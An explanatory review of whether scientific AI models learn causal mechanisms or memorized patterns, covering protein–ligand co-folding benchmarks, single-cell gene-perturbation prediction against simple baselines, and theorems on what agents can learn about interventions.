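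The objection does not apply to overlapping atoms, which are impossible wherever the ligand sits. It is also weaker for the charged versions of ATP, because the models could have placed them elsewhere on the protein's surface.

Another referee noted that confidence was above 90 for the original complexes but fell below 90 after the changes, where predictions of side chains and ligands are less reliable. Masters and colleagues responded with the test on 285 complexes. Its cutoff of 80 means it only partly answers the objection, but it does show that a model can be moderately confident without having responded to a disrupted site. The same referee asked for experimental evidence that the changes weaken binding. The paper relies on simulations instead, though packing and inversion would almost certainly weaken it.

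Simple physical methods also performed poorly. In their reply, the researchers reported that Smina, a docking program, was run on the altered complexes and placed ATP within 2.3 Å of its original pose after packing, and glucose with three methyl groups within 1.1 Å. Smina used protein structures that a co-folding model had predicted with the ligand present, so the structures may already have had space for the ligand. Still, failing such a test does not prove memorization, since a program that has not memorized past structures can fail it too.

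The models' inputs offer a more specific explanation. Changing 11 of about 300 residues hardly affects which related proteins a database search finds, so the alignment probably stayed the same. In the archive, the overall shape of an ATP-binding enzyme and the residues that hold ATP nearly always occur together. A model can therefore predict those structures well by associating ATP with the enzyme family, without working out what each residue contributes. The altered proteins separate the overall shape from the residues that hold ATP, much as swapping the letters on an X-ray separated the label from the disease.

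### Accuracy and similarity to the training data

The mutation tests use artificial proteins, but memorization should also affect predictions for real ones. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) collected 2,600 protein–ligand structures released after September 2021 and compared each with the training data. Their similarity score multiplies how much of the pocket matches a training structure by how closely the two ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. An 80% pocket match and a 60% ligand overlap give a score of 48.

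All four models (AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix) were less accurate on complexes less similar to their training data. Unfamiliar complexes might simply be harder to predict, so the researchers used docking as a control. They removed each ligand from its experimental structure and had a physics-based program put it back. The program did about equally well at all levels of similarity. It had the advantage of a pocket already shaped for the ligand, but its results suggest that the unfamiliar complexes are not physically unusual.

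Another baseline, which used almost no physics, laid the new ligand over the one in the most similar training structure and made small adjustments. On complexes similar to the training data, it nearly matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy by the 2 Å criterion. Copying known poses could therefore explain much of AlphaFold 3's success on such complexes, though this doesn't prove that the model works that way. In the PoseBusters benchmark, 87% of complexes scored above 50 for similarity, so the 81% figure is weak evidence about new kinds of binding.

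The models usually found the right pocket even when they got the pose wrong. Most of their successes at low similarity involved ligands with at least 100 close relatives in the training data, such as common cofactors, which appear in many proteins. Training on a molecule in varied settings seems to help, as training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped FourCastNet. More data alone did not help Boltz-2, which trained on over 25,000 more archive entries than Boltz-1 but was no better on unfamiliar complexes.

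In 23% of predictions, the ligand was too close to the protein, and in 16% part of the ligand was a mirror image of what the input specified. A version of Boltz-1 that applies simple physical corrections while generating a structure fixed most of these errors, but its accuracy still depended on similarity to the training data. Goddard and Croll (2026), who also counted errors in the types of chemical bonds, found mistakes in more than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3, OpenFold 3 and Boltz-2 predicted.

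### Hundreds of unpublished structures of one viral protein

The best evidence in the models' favor comes from Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*. During a drug discovery project, they had determined 551 structures of small molecules bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. The structures were unpublished, so none of the models could have trained on them, and 489 were clear enough to use for scoring.

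| Method | Poses within 2 Å |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (physics-based docking) | 40% |

The docking program used one fixed structure of Mac1, and a referee noted that a different choice could have changed the program's score. For each new ligand, Kim and colleagues found the most similar ligand in the training data. AlphaFold 3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how similar the two ligands were, and it placed some molecules within 1 Å even though they were very different from any in the training data.

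The two studies measured similarity differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the benchmark. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures. Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in their pockets, and they warn that molecules with different chemical structures can bind in nearly the same way. Up to 326 earlier Mac1 structures from the same project were public before the models' training cutoffs, and the new ligands mostly belong to four chemical families. The models may have learned from earlier structures which contacts matter in this pocket.

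AlphaFold 3's predictions of the protein's shape support this reading. Some ligands cause a loop of Mac1 to swing about 8 Å into an open position, and AlphaFold 3 predicted this in none of the 20 cases. It correctly predicted a twist in the protein's backbone in 4 of 19 cases and wrongly predicted one in 8 others. The crystal may have helped stabilize some of these shapes, so the test is not entirely fair. But AlphaFold 3 often put the ligand in the right place even when it got the protein's shape wrong. In their reply to referees, published with *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, the researchers called their interpretation of this "somewhat unsettling." They suggest that the models rely on familiar contacts rather than modeling the physics of the whole complex.

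Kim and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate molecules that bind from molecules that don't, using 2,340 molecules that earlier projects had tested in the laboratory against three other proteins. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen binder scores higher than a randomly chosen non-binder; guessing would give 50%. AlphaFold 3's confidence reached 56%, 61% and 46% on the three proteins. Docking reached between 71% and 79%, but the comparison favors docking because it had been used to select these molecules. Boltz-2, which has a separate component trained on binding strength, ranged from 68% to 84%. AlphaFold 3's poor result fits the referee's point about Masters' tests that its confidence score is not designed to measure whether a molecule binds.

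### Familiar, new and impossible pockets

Some of the conflict between the studies comes from differences in what was new in each. The models are accurate and can beat docking when new ligands bind in a well-studied pocket, as in Mac1. They are less accurate when a ligand binds in a familiar pocket in an unfamiliar way.

Results on new pockets are mixed. *zPocket* (2026) tests predictors on pockets with no record before the training cutoff. One that used the internal features of co-folding models beat the baselines at locating these pockets, so those features carry some general information about where ligands bind. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested a version of Boltz-1 on 253 complexes of cell-surface receptors from families outside its training data. Its top pose was within 2.5 Å of the true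 one in only 37% of cases. It often placed ligands that bind elsewhere on the receptor in the main pocket, though its confidence was consistently low when it did so. The study comes from Schrödinger, which sells physics-based software, but one of its results counts against simple memorization, since accuracy showed no clear trend with the similarity of the receptor or the ligand to the training data.

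When a pocket is altered so that the ligand can no longer bind, the models tend to fall back on the familiar pose. A model would produce most of these results if it had learned which chemical groups usually touch which parts of a pocket, without calculating the balance of forces each time. It would handle new Mac1 ligands, miss the moving loop and leave ATP in a ruined site. This hypothesis less easily explains why AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the altered glucose away, so the models are probably also somewhat sensitive to shape and charge. Such a model is useful to a chemist modifying a known drug for a known target. It is riskier for predicting whether a mutation will make a protein resistant to a drug, because the models respond least reliably to that kind of change.

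### The dispute over a learned energy function

Researchers had a similar argument about AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins without ligands. The probability of a shape with energy E at temperature T is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is a constant, so molecules spend most of their time in low-energy shapes. A model that had learned how E depends on sequence and shape could compare how likely different shapes are for any sequence, including a mutated one.

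Škrinjar and colleagues take the view that AlphaFold 2 used evolutionary data to learn an approximate version of the energy function. They point out that it could predict the structures of difficult proteins with no relatives among the known structures. But Outeiral, Nissley and Deane titled a 2022 paper "Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding," and in 2024 Chakravarty and colleagues attributed AlphaFold's predictions for proteins that switch between two shapes to memorized structures. The two positions are partly compatible, since a model could recognize a good final shape without having learned how a protein folds into it.

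Later work on AlphaFold 3 supports the skeptics. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) tested the model on 400 proteins, scoring accuracy on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It averaged 0.94 with alignments of related sequences and 0.54 without them. With alignments, the predicted shapes barely changed until the researchers replaced more than 40% of the residues with deliberately harmful ones. In a subset of 61 proteins, ten randomly chosen related sequences worked nearly as well as a full alignment, while sequences from unrelated proteins did not help. A protein's energy depends on its own sequence, not on those of its relatives, so a model with a good energy function should rely less on the alignment and respond more to the mutations. Feldman and Skolnick compare AlphaFold 3 to an advanced system for recognizing known folds.

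Researchers copied internal activity from a nearly perfect prediction into runs on unrelated proteins that AlphaFold 3 had predicted poorly. The model's estimates of the distances between residues became much more certain. This shows that the copied activity can control certainty, and that it need not come from a good match between the sequence and the shape.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) tested Boltz-2 more directly by estimating how often it would generate each possible shape, including very rare ones. In experiments, the tiny protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but only 0.0025% of Boltz-2's samples are outside the folded state. By the formula above, the folded state is favored by about 0.2 kT in experiments, from kT × ln(55/45), and by about 10.6 kT in Boltz-2. Boltz-2 predicts the right shape for chignolin but greatly overestimates its stability.

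For the bacterial protein EF-Tu, Boltz-2 also generated a half-open shape, between two known forms, that has no match in its training data. One standard set of physical energy formulas gives this shape a local energy minimum, as a real intermediate state would have. A second set does not, so the evidence that Boltz-2 found a real state is only suggestive. Experiments show that EF-Tu opens when the molecule GDP is attached. Boltz-2 gave the open form with GDP a probability of only 0.0009%, even though the physical formulas put its energy close to that of the closed forms.

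Hasyim also examined three complexes from the benchmark of Škrinjar and colleagues. In the first, Boltz-2 found the correct pose 74% of the time, although that pose looked little like anything in its training data. In the second, the correct pose was similar to a training structure, so recalling poses and applying physics would lead to the same answer. In the third, every pose that Boltz-2 favored resembled its training data far more than the correct pose did, and all were at least 20 Å from where the ligand binds.

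## Predicting what a gene edit does to a cell

The models of weather and protein binding learned mainly from observations. Models of cells can also learn from interventions, experiments in which biologists silenced or activated a gene and measured the effect on other genes. These models don't have to infer the effects of interventions from associations alone, so they should have a better chance of learning causes.

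### From experiments to virtual cells

A gene is active when the cell copies it into RNA, and the number of copies is the gene's *expression*. To change a gene's expression, researchers use CRISPR, a molecular tool that a short guide sequence directs to a chosen gene. One version silences the gene and another activates it. Neither rewrites the DNA, so both are edits only in a loose sense. Researchers mix guides for hundreds or thousands of genes into one dish, so chance largely decides which cell gets which guide. Cells that receive a guide with no target serve as controls. The researchers then break the cells open and count the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell. The average expression of the other genes across all cells with a given silencing guide estimates their expression under do(target gene = off), in Pearl's notation.

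Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form nearly 200 million pairs, too many to test in every type of cell. *Single-cell foundation models* are meant to predict the results of the experiments that haven't been run. Developers typically train them on millions of unedited cells by hiding the expression of some genes and having the model predict it from the rest. They then fine-tune the model on a perturbation experiment and use it to predict the effects of untested edits. Expectations for these models were high. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the developers of one, Geneformer, as writing that it "gained a fundamental understanding of network dynamics."

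### Adding up two edits

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They first used data from an experiment that activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in leukemia cells. They fine-tuned the models on all the single edits and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other half.

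The most important baseline adds the effects of the two single edits. If y_A and y_B are the expression levels after each edit alone and y_control is the level in control cells, the prediction for the pair is

y_add = y_A + y_B − y_control

Expression is on a logarithmic scale here. In the invented example below, each step of 1 stands for a doubling.

| Measured gene | Control | A activated | B activated | Additive prediction | Both activated |
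|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Q | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| R | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 6 |

For gene P, A alone doubles expression, B alone quadruples it, and together they raise it eightfold, or by 3 on a log2 scale, so there is no interaction. Gene Q rises by 2 on that scale instead of the expected 3, a *buffering* interaction that could happen if A and B act through the same pathway. Gene R rises by 3 instead of 1, a *synergistic* interaction, as if each edit removed one of two brakes. The benchmark measured error as the distance between predicted and observed expression, which is √(0² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 for the additive baseline. A "no change" baseline, which always predicts the control values, has an error of √(3² + 2² + 3²) ≈ 4.7.

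The additive baseline uses no data on pairs and cannot represent an interaction, yet all seven models had substantially larger errors. Most of the measured responses were close to additive, with 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. A model could therefore have a larger average error than the baseline and still predict interactions better, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this separately. They counted a model as predicting an interaction wherever its output differed enough from the additive sum.

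None of the models detected interactions better than the "no change" baseline, which finds them only by accident. For gene Q, the baseline predicts 4 where the sum is 7, so it flags buffering wherever the single edits have large effects. The deep-learning models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted synergy and were usually wrong when they did.

Three of the five foundation models had no built-in way to predict expression after an edit, so the researchers had to add one. All the data came from cancer cell lines, which Geneformer's developers had excluded from its training. However, the researchers asked each model's developers to review their code, and other groups reached similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, by Wong, Hill and Moccia at Pfizer (2025), also reports a simple baseline that outperformed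 the best deep-learning models.

### The same answer for every edit

When a single edit is absent from the training data, there are no measured effects to add up, so the simplest baseline predicts the average response to all the edits that are in the data. None of the deep-learning models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested on this task consistently beat this baseline. For most measured genes, three of the foundation models gave the same prediction whichever gene the experimenters had edited, so they were hardly using the edited gene's identity.

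A model that does this can still score well. Suppose editing gene X changes four measured genes as shown in the first row below, and the usual score is the correlation between the predicted and true changes from the control cells.

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True change after editing X | +3 | +3 | −2 | −4 | |
| Average change over all edits | +3 | +2 | −2 | −3 | 0.99 |
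| A model that gets X's peculiarities backwards | +3 | +1 | −2 | −2 | 0.92 |

Edit X differs from the average edit in two ways: it raises gene 2 by 1 more and lowers gene 4 by 1 more. The last model predicts the opposite differences, yet it scores 0.92. If we subtract the average response from both the prediction and the truth before correlating them, the model's score drops to −1. A prediction of the average response becomes zero for every gene, so its correlation is undefined.

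*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) applied this correction to ten datasets. On the usual score, the average response beat all three tested models on every dataset. One of the models, GEARS, tended to score higher on datasets where different edits produced more similar responses (a correlation of 0.95). After the correction, every method scored low on new single edits.

They also investigated why the responses are so alike. Some experiments targeted genes that work together, such as genes for cell growth, so similar responses are expected. In a line of retinal cells, another cause was that many edits damage the chromosomes, which makes the cells stop dividing. In that dataset, 46% of edited cells were in the growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of control cells. When the researchers matched the phases more closely, the models' scores fell.

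The average response is a real effect of editing cells, unlike the lettering on the COVID-19 X-rays, which had nothing to do with the disease. It is still a shortcut, because a biologist choosing which gene to silence needs to know how the options differ, and the average is the same for all of them.

The models had learned a little more than this. After the correction, scGPT, one of the foundation models, scored slightly above the others. It was especially accurate for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. It could also partly predict which untested edits would destabilize the chromosomes. It ranked a destabilizing edit above a harmless one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

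### Disputed metrics and a public contest

Some metrics can also make a good model look bad. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) argues that a metric is worth using only if it clearly separates a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Of the 13 metrics tested on 14 datasets, several common ones often failed to do this. On metrics that passed, deep-learning models beat the average, "no change" and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive baseline.

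One metric that passed gives more weight to the genes that an edit changes most. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze, two of the benchmark's three authors, discussed this proposal in a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*. They noted that looking only at the most affected genes leaves out all the negative examples, so a model that wrongly predicts changes in the other genes is not penalized. But if every gene is included, noise in the thousands of unaffected genes can hide the signal.

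Many models output a single expression profile per edit, which evaluation software then copies many times to match the number of real cells. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, showed that a standard significance test treats these copies as independent measurements. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large, so tiny predicted changes pass as significant. On one metric, considering more genes changed which method came first in 87% of their comparisons. They then ranked eight methods in a way that limits this problem. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) that used a public catalog of gene functions came first. A random forest that instead used gene representations from a foundation model came second, so pretraining on unedited cells evidently captured something useful.

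*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 13 methods, 25 datasets and 24 metrics. On most datasets, predicted and observed expression correlated above 0.95, largely because most genes barely change after an edit. Predicting which genes would change was much harder. PerturbNet, a model that predicts a whole population of cells instead of one average profile, got 56% of the 100 most affected genes right on average, while most other methods failed at this on several datasets. Additive and linear baselines remained hard to beat on pairs of edits, and no method consistently predicted responses in one cell type from those in another.

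The research nonprofit Arc Institute runs an annual contest on this problem, the Virtual Cell Challenge. For the first contest, in 2025, it silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, which differ from the cancer cells in most training data. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, entries improved significantly at telling edits apart and at identifying the affected genes, but almost all did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes.

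Part of the gain came from how predictions were scored. The test of telling edits apart measured whether each prediction was closer to the true response to its edit than to the responses to other edits, and a team could raise this score by predicting larger changes. Arc Institute points out that this alone was not enough to reach the top, since teams also had to identify the affected genes. The winning team combined a new foundation model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded to edits in the training data. The team reported that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics.

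Some critics now regard the question as open. The 2026 review by Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, whose first author also led the 2025 benchmark, cites studies in which foundation models do better on some metrics and concludes that "the jury is still out." It recommends metrics that match the intended use. The average response might be enough to estimate how stressed edited cells will be, but it is useless for choosing a drug target.

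### Regulation or co-expression

A model's predictions can also show whether it has learned which genes control which. Suppose gene R switches on both S and T. In unedited cells, S and T rise and fall together, so a model can use S to fill in T when T is hidden. But silencing S leaves T unchanged, because R is a confounder and S has no effect on T. Biologists call the association between S and T *co-expression* and the causal links from R *regulation*. Training a model to fill in hidden genes rewards it for learning either one.

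Alwani and Wang's *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* introduces a benchmark called PerturbCausal. Four models predict the effects of gene edits, and four algorithms reconstruct causal graphs from those predictions. The benchmark then compares the graphs with links found in real experiments. The baseline was a sparse linear regression fitted only to control cells, which show associations but not the effects of interventions. Three of the four models, GEARS, CPA and Geneformer, did not significantly outperform it.

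STATE, a 2025 model from Arc Institute, had an F1 score of 0.462. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are real with the share of real links found. If the two shares were equal, STATE would have found 46% of the real links, and 54% of its predicted links would have been wrong.

Alwani and Wang found that the models predict similar, widespread changes for every edit. A causal algorithm treats a change in gene T after an edit to gene S as evidence that S affects T, so widespread changes produce false links. Rescaling the predictions to realistic sizes closed only about 40% of the gap. The rest comes from how the changes in different genes vary together, which rescaling does not alter.

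Attention weights indicate how much a transformer draws on one gene when it processes another, and some biologists take them to show which genes regulate which others. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this interpretation of Geneformer against experiments that silenced genes in leukemia cells. For each silenced gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention link to it. A gene that changed ranked above one that did not 70.4% of the time, compared with 70.3% when genes were ranked by correlation. Attention did better than correlation in retinal cells (75% against 66%) and worse when the experimenters activated genes instead of silencing them (55% against 65%).

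Both did worse than the much cruder method of ranking genes by how much their expression varies from cell to cell, which gave 88%. This is the average-response shortcut again, since the ranking ignores which gene the experimenters silenced and is therefore the same for every edit. Combining attention with a few simple statistics of this kind gave no better predictions than the statistics alone.

Kendiukhov also switched off some of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, units that each compute their own set of attention weights. Switching off the 50 heads that best matched a database of known regulation lowered the score only from 0.704 to 0.701, which is within the noise. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Regulation could still be represented outside the attention weights, but a related study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell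 Foundation Models* (2026), traced circuits inside such models and found little sign of it. The traced links correctly predicted whether silencing one gene would raise or lower another 56.4% of the time, barely better than chance, and predicted almost nothing about the size of the change.

### Why the interventions were not enough

One possible explanation is noise. Sequencing misses many of the RNA copies in a cell, and some datasets contain few cells per edit. The median is 45 cells per edit in one dataset that Panagopoulos and colleagues used, compared with 1,045 in the data from the first Virtual Cell Challenge. Measuring a cell also destroys it, so nobody can compare the same cell before and after an edit. Repeated experiments often agree only modestly, especially when the edit has a weak effect, and no model can be expected to predict the parts of a result that change between repeats.

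Noise cannot be the whole explanation. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the signal was reproducible in 32 test settings, which included drugs and immune signals as well as gene edits, and scored models against that estimate. Predicting the average response recovered 33% of the reproducible signal, and the best earlier model able to cover most of the settings recovered 31%, so both missed about two-thirds of it.

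Another explanation is that the training data contain many cells but few different edits. One leukemia dataset has about 300,000 edited cells and only 2,057 different edits. More cells give a better estimate of each edit's effect, but a model needs more edits to learn how the effect depends on the gene. Even a large set of edits may not determine the effect of an untested one.

The benchmark by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues supports this explanation. Pretraining on millions of unedited cells helped little. Only a linear model trained on edits in a different cell line consistently beat all the other methods. Those edits included the genes in the test, so the model could use effects measured in one kind of cell to predict effects in another. The third-placed team in the first Virtual Cell Challenge similarly combined measured responses from several other cell lines. According to the headline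 of DeepTech深科技's report on the second contest, *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), the top seven teams all looked for answers in real experiments. Reusing measurements is a sensible way to predict, but it does not help with a gene that nobody has edited in any cell.

The training objective may also have been wrong. Suppose an edit is equally likely to move a gene 1 unit above or 1 unit below the average response, and the model cannot predict which. Predicting the average gives a squared error of 1 every time, while guessing "above" gives 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. A model trained to minimize squared error will therefore predict the average whenever it is uncertain, and with noisy data and few edits it is uncertain most of the time. Li and colleagues observed this in scGPT, whose predictions moved closer to the population average the longer they fine-tuned it.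 Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, traced the problem to error measures that count all genes equally although only a few respond, and proposed weighting the responsive genes more heavily in both training and scoring.

Google DeepMind released CellGemma on December 1, 2026. The researchers subtracted the average response from the training data and trained the model on what was left. It recovered 49% of the achievable signal and was the only model with such broad coverage to beat the average response.

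Wang and colleagues also used CellGemma to search for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can target. The model predicted the effects of 15,000 compounds and of silencing every gene. In laboratory tests of treatments absent from its training data, some of the compounds it had prioritized increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. These were correct predictions about new interventions, and a model that predicted only the average response could not have made them. It is harder to tell what made them possible, because CellGemma was also trained on far more interventions than most earlier models, nearly 16,000 across 235 cell lines.

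## What a learner can know about interventions it never made

CellGemma could learn from nearly 16,000 interventions because biologists had already carried them out. A learner that has only observations lacks data from interventions, and more observations of the same kind do not make up for it.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that X and Y are each 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and that they agree 80% of the time. However long we watch them, we learn only these four frequencies:

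| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 40% | 10% |
| X = 1 | 10% | 40% |

In one world that fits the table, X causes Y. A coin toss decides X, and Y takes the same value 80% of the time, so setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.8. In another, Y causes X. The coin toss decides Y, and X takes the same value 80% of the time. Setting X to 1 doesn't affect Y here, so Y still equals 1 with probability 0.5.

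If there may also be hidden causes, the table is consistent with any probability from 0.4 to 0.9 that Y would be 1 if X were set to 1. Setting X to 1 changes nothing in the half of cases where X is already 1, and Y is 1 in four-fifths of those, which contributes 0.4. What Y would have been in the other half is unknown, so those cases could add anything from 0 to 0.5.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved the *causal hierarchy theorem*, the general result that information at one of Pearl's three levels almost always leaves some questions at the higher levels open. Here "almost always" means that if a causal model is drawn at random from all those with the same observable quantities, using any smooth probability distribution, the chance that a lower level settles everything at a higher level is zero.

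In some causal models, experiments also determine the counterfactuals, as when Y always copies X. But observations alone never determine the effects of interventions, because for every causal model there is another with the same observations and different effects. When quantities are associated, one can build the second model by having a single hidden cause produce all of them, so that none affects another. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) sums this up as "correlation never implies causation absent assumptions."

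A lack of association is no more conclusive, as an example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows. Two hidden coins determine whether each patient takes a treatment and whether they recover. Patients take the treatment only if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin lands tails and second lands heads, but they never take it because their coins differ. In the records, half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. If everyone took the treatment, 75% would recover.

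The theorem does not rule out causal inference. The adjustment for severity in the hospital example gives the right answer if the assumed graph is right, and Bareinboim and colleagues devote much of their work to such methods. A learner could also guess correctly. A network with an inductive bias towards "X causes Y" would be right in the first world and wrong in the second, but it could not determine from its training data which world it was in.

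### What good decisions reveal

Three results seem to suggest the opposite. The oldest idea behind them is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." Their proof establishes much less than the title states. It shows only that some best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which is also true of a device that does the same thing in every state.

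Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent making good decisions across a large enough set of changed conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The proof uses an agent's choices as measurements. Take the two worlds above and an agent that bets on the value of Y, winning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An experimenter sets X to 1 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 0. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If p stands for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), the chance that Y is 1 is qp. Betting on 1 becomes the better choice once qp exceeds one half, so an agent that always chooses well switches its bet at

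q* = 1/(2p)

If X causes Y, the switch comes at 0.625. If Y causes X, p is 0.5, and betting on 0 remains better for every q below 1. Someone who knows the payoffs and sees only the bets can therefore work out p.

Richens and Everitt repeat this for every variable, holding the others fixed. They start with the variables that directly affect the payoff, then move to the causes of those variables, and so on. This recovers the causal graph and all its probabilities for everything that influences the payoff, including variables the agent never observes.

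Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem also has an approximate version. An agent's *regret* is how much less payoff it gets on average than the best possible choice would give. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may bet wrongly near the switching point, where both bets are almost equally good. If X causes Y, the agent could switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, which puts the estimate of p between 0.76 and 0.84 and still rules out 0.5. When regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links. If the allowed regret is large enough, even an agent that chooses at random stays within it, and its choices reveal nothing about what causes what.

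The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must have low regret under every *local intervention*, which sets, shifts or otherwise changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. It must also have low regret under every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment, as a forecast does not affect the weather.
- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent would have no reason to learn about it.
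- A few finely tuned environments are exempt, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoff but never its average.

This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because the first condition already contains answers to questions about interventions. The agent's bets under do(X = 1) depend on what do(X = 1) does. Richens and Everitt point out that the two theorems together imply that observations alone could not produce such an agent. At q = 0.8, the best bet is 1 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X. A learner trained only on the table cannot tell which applies. If it bets on 1, it loses 0.20 on average when Y causes X, and if it bets on 0, it loses 0.28 on average when X causes Y.

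### Agents that can reach many goals

In the second result, the goals change while the environment stays the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an agent that sees the full state of its environment and receives goals made up of at most n steps. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

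Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens 70% of the time. We let it choose between two goals for ten pushes, having the door open at most r times or having it open more than r times. The robot must commit to one goal with its first action. For r = 6, the better choice is "more than 6," which succeeds 65% of the time. For r = 7, it is "at most 7," which succeeds 62% of the time. A robot that chooses well therefore switches at r = 7, and from this we can infer that the door opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

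Repeating this for every state and action gives the probability P of each possible next state. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With n = 101 and δ = 0.2, the limit is about 0.07 for an outcome with a probability of 0.7. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the limit is 0.005, which is five times the probability. An agent can therefore be quite capable without knowing much about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model, since it only has to know which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be learned about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect.

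Here the agent only needs to know the effects of its own actions, which is a narrower kind of causal knowledge. If the state consists of X and Y together, the agent can plan using the probability of each next pair, given the current pair and an action, without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed one. Like the first theorem, this result assumes that the agent is competent, and that competence already includes success in situations that its own actions brought about.

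### Learning to experiment from recordings

The third result is experimental and concerns what counts as an observation. If a notebook records that someone set X to 1 a hundred times and that Y was 1 in 80 of those trials, a person who only reads the notebook still learns that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is about 0.8, because the recorded data come from interventions.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network could learn from such recordings how to investigate systems it had never seen. Each system had five variables, A to E, connected by a random causal graph. In the recordings, an expert program set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed. The expert was then given a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention for achieving it. The network was trained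 only to imitate the expert's actions.

In all the training systems, D had no influence on E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test systems, D was the strongest influence on E. The network ran its own experiments on the test systems and then earned close to the highest possible reward, which it could not have done by observing alone.

Simple rules can also earn a good reward on this task. One is to repeat the experimental action that gave the goal variable its highest value. Another is to pick the action that changed the goal variable most, reversing its direction if necessary, and two others rely on correlations. The network's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules, so it had probably learned to use the causal structure that its experiments revealed.

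The experimenting itself was less impressive, because the expert always worked through the variables in order and the network could copy that routine. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network experimented on just those five, even for combinations it had never seen. But it did not have to work out which variables mattered or invent an experiment to decide between two hypotheses.

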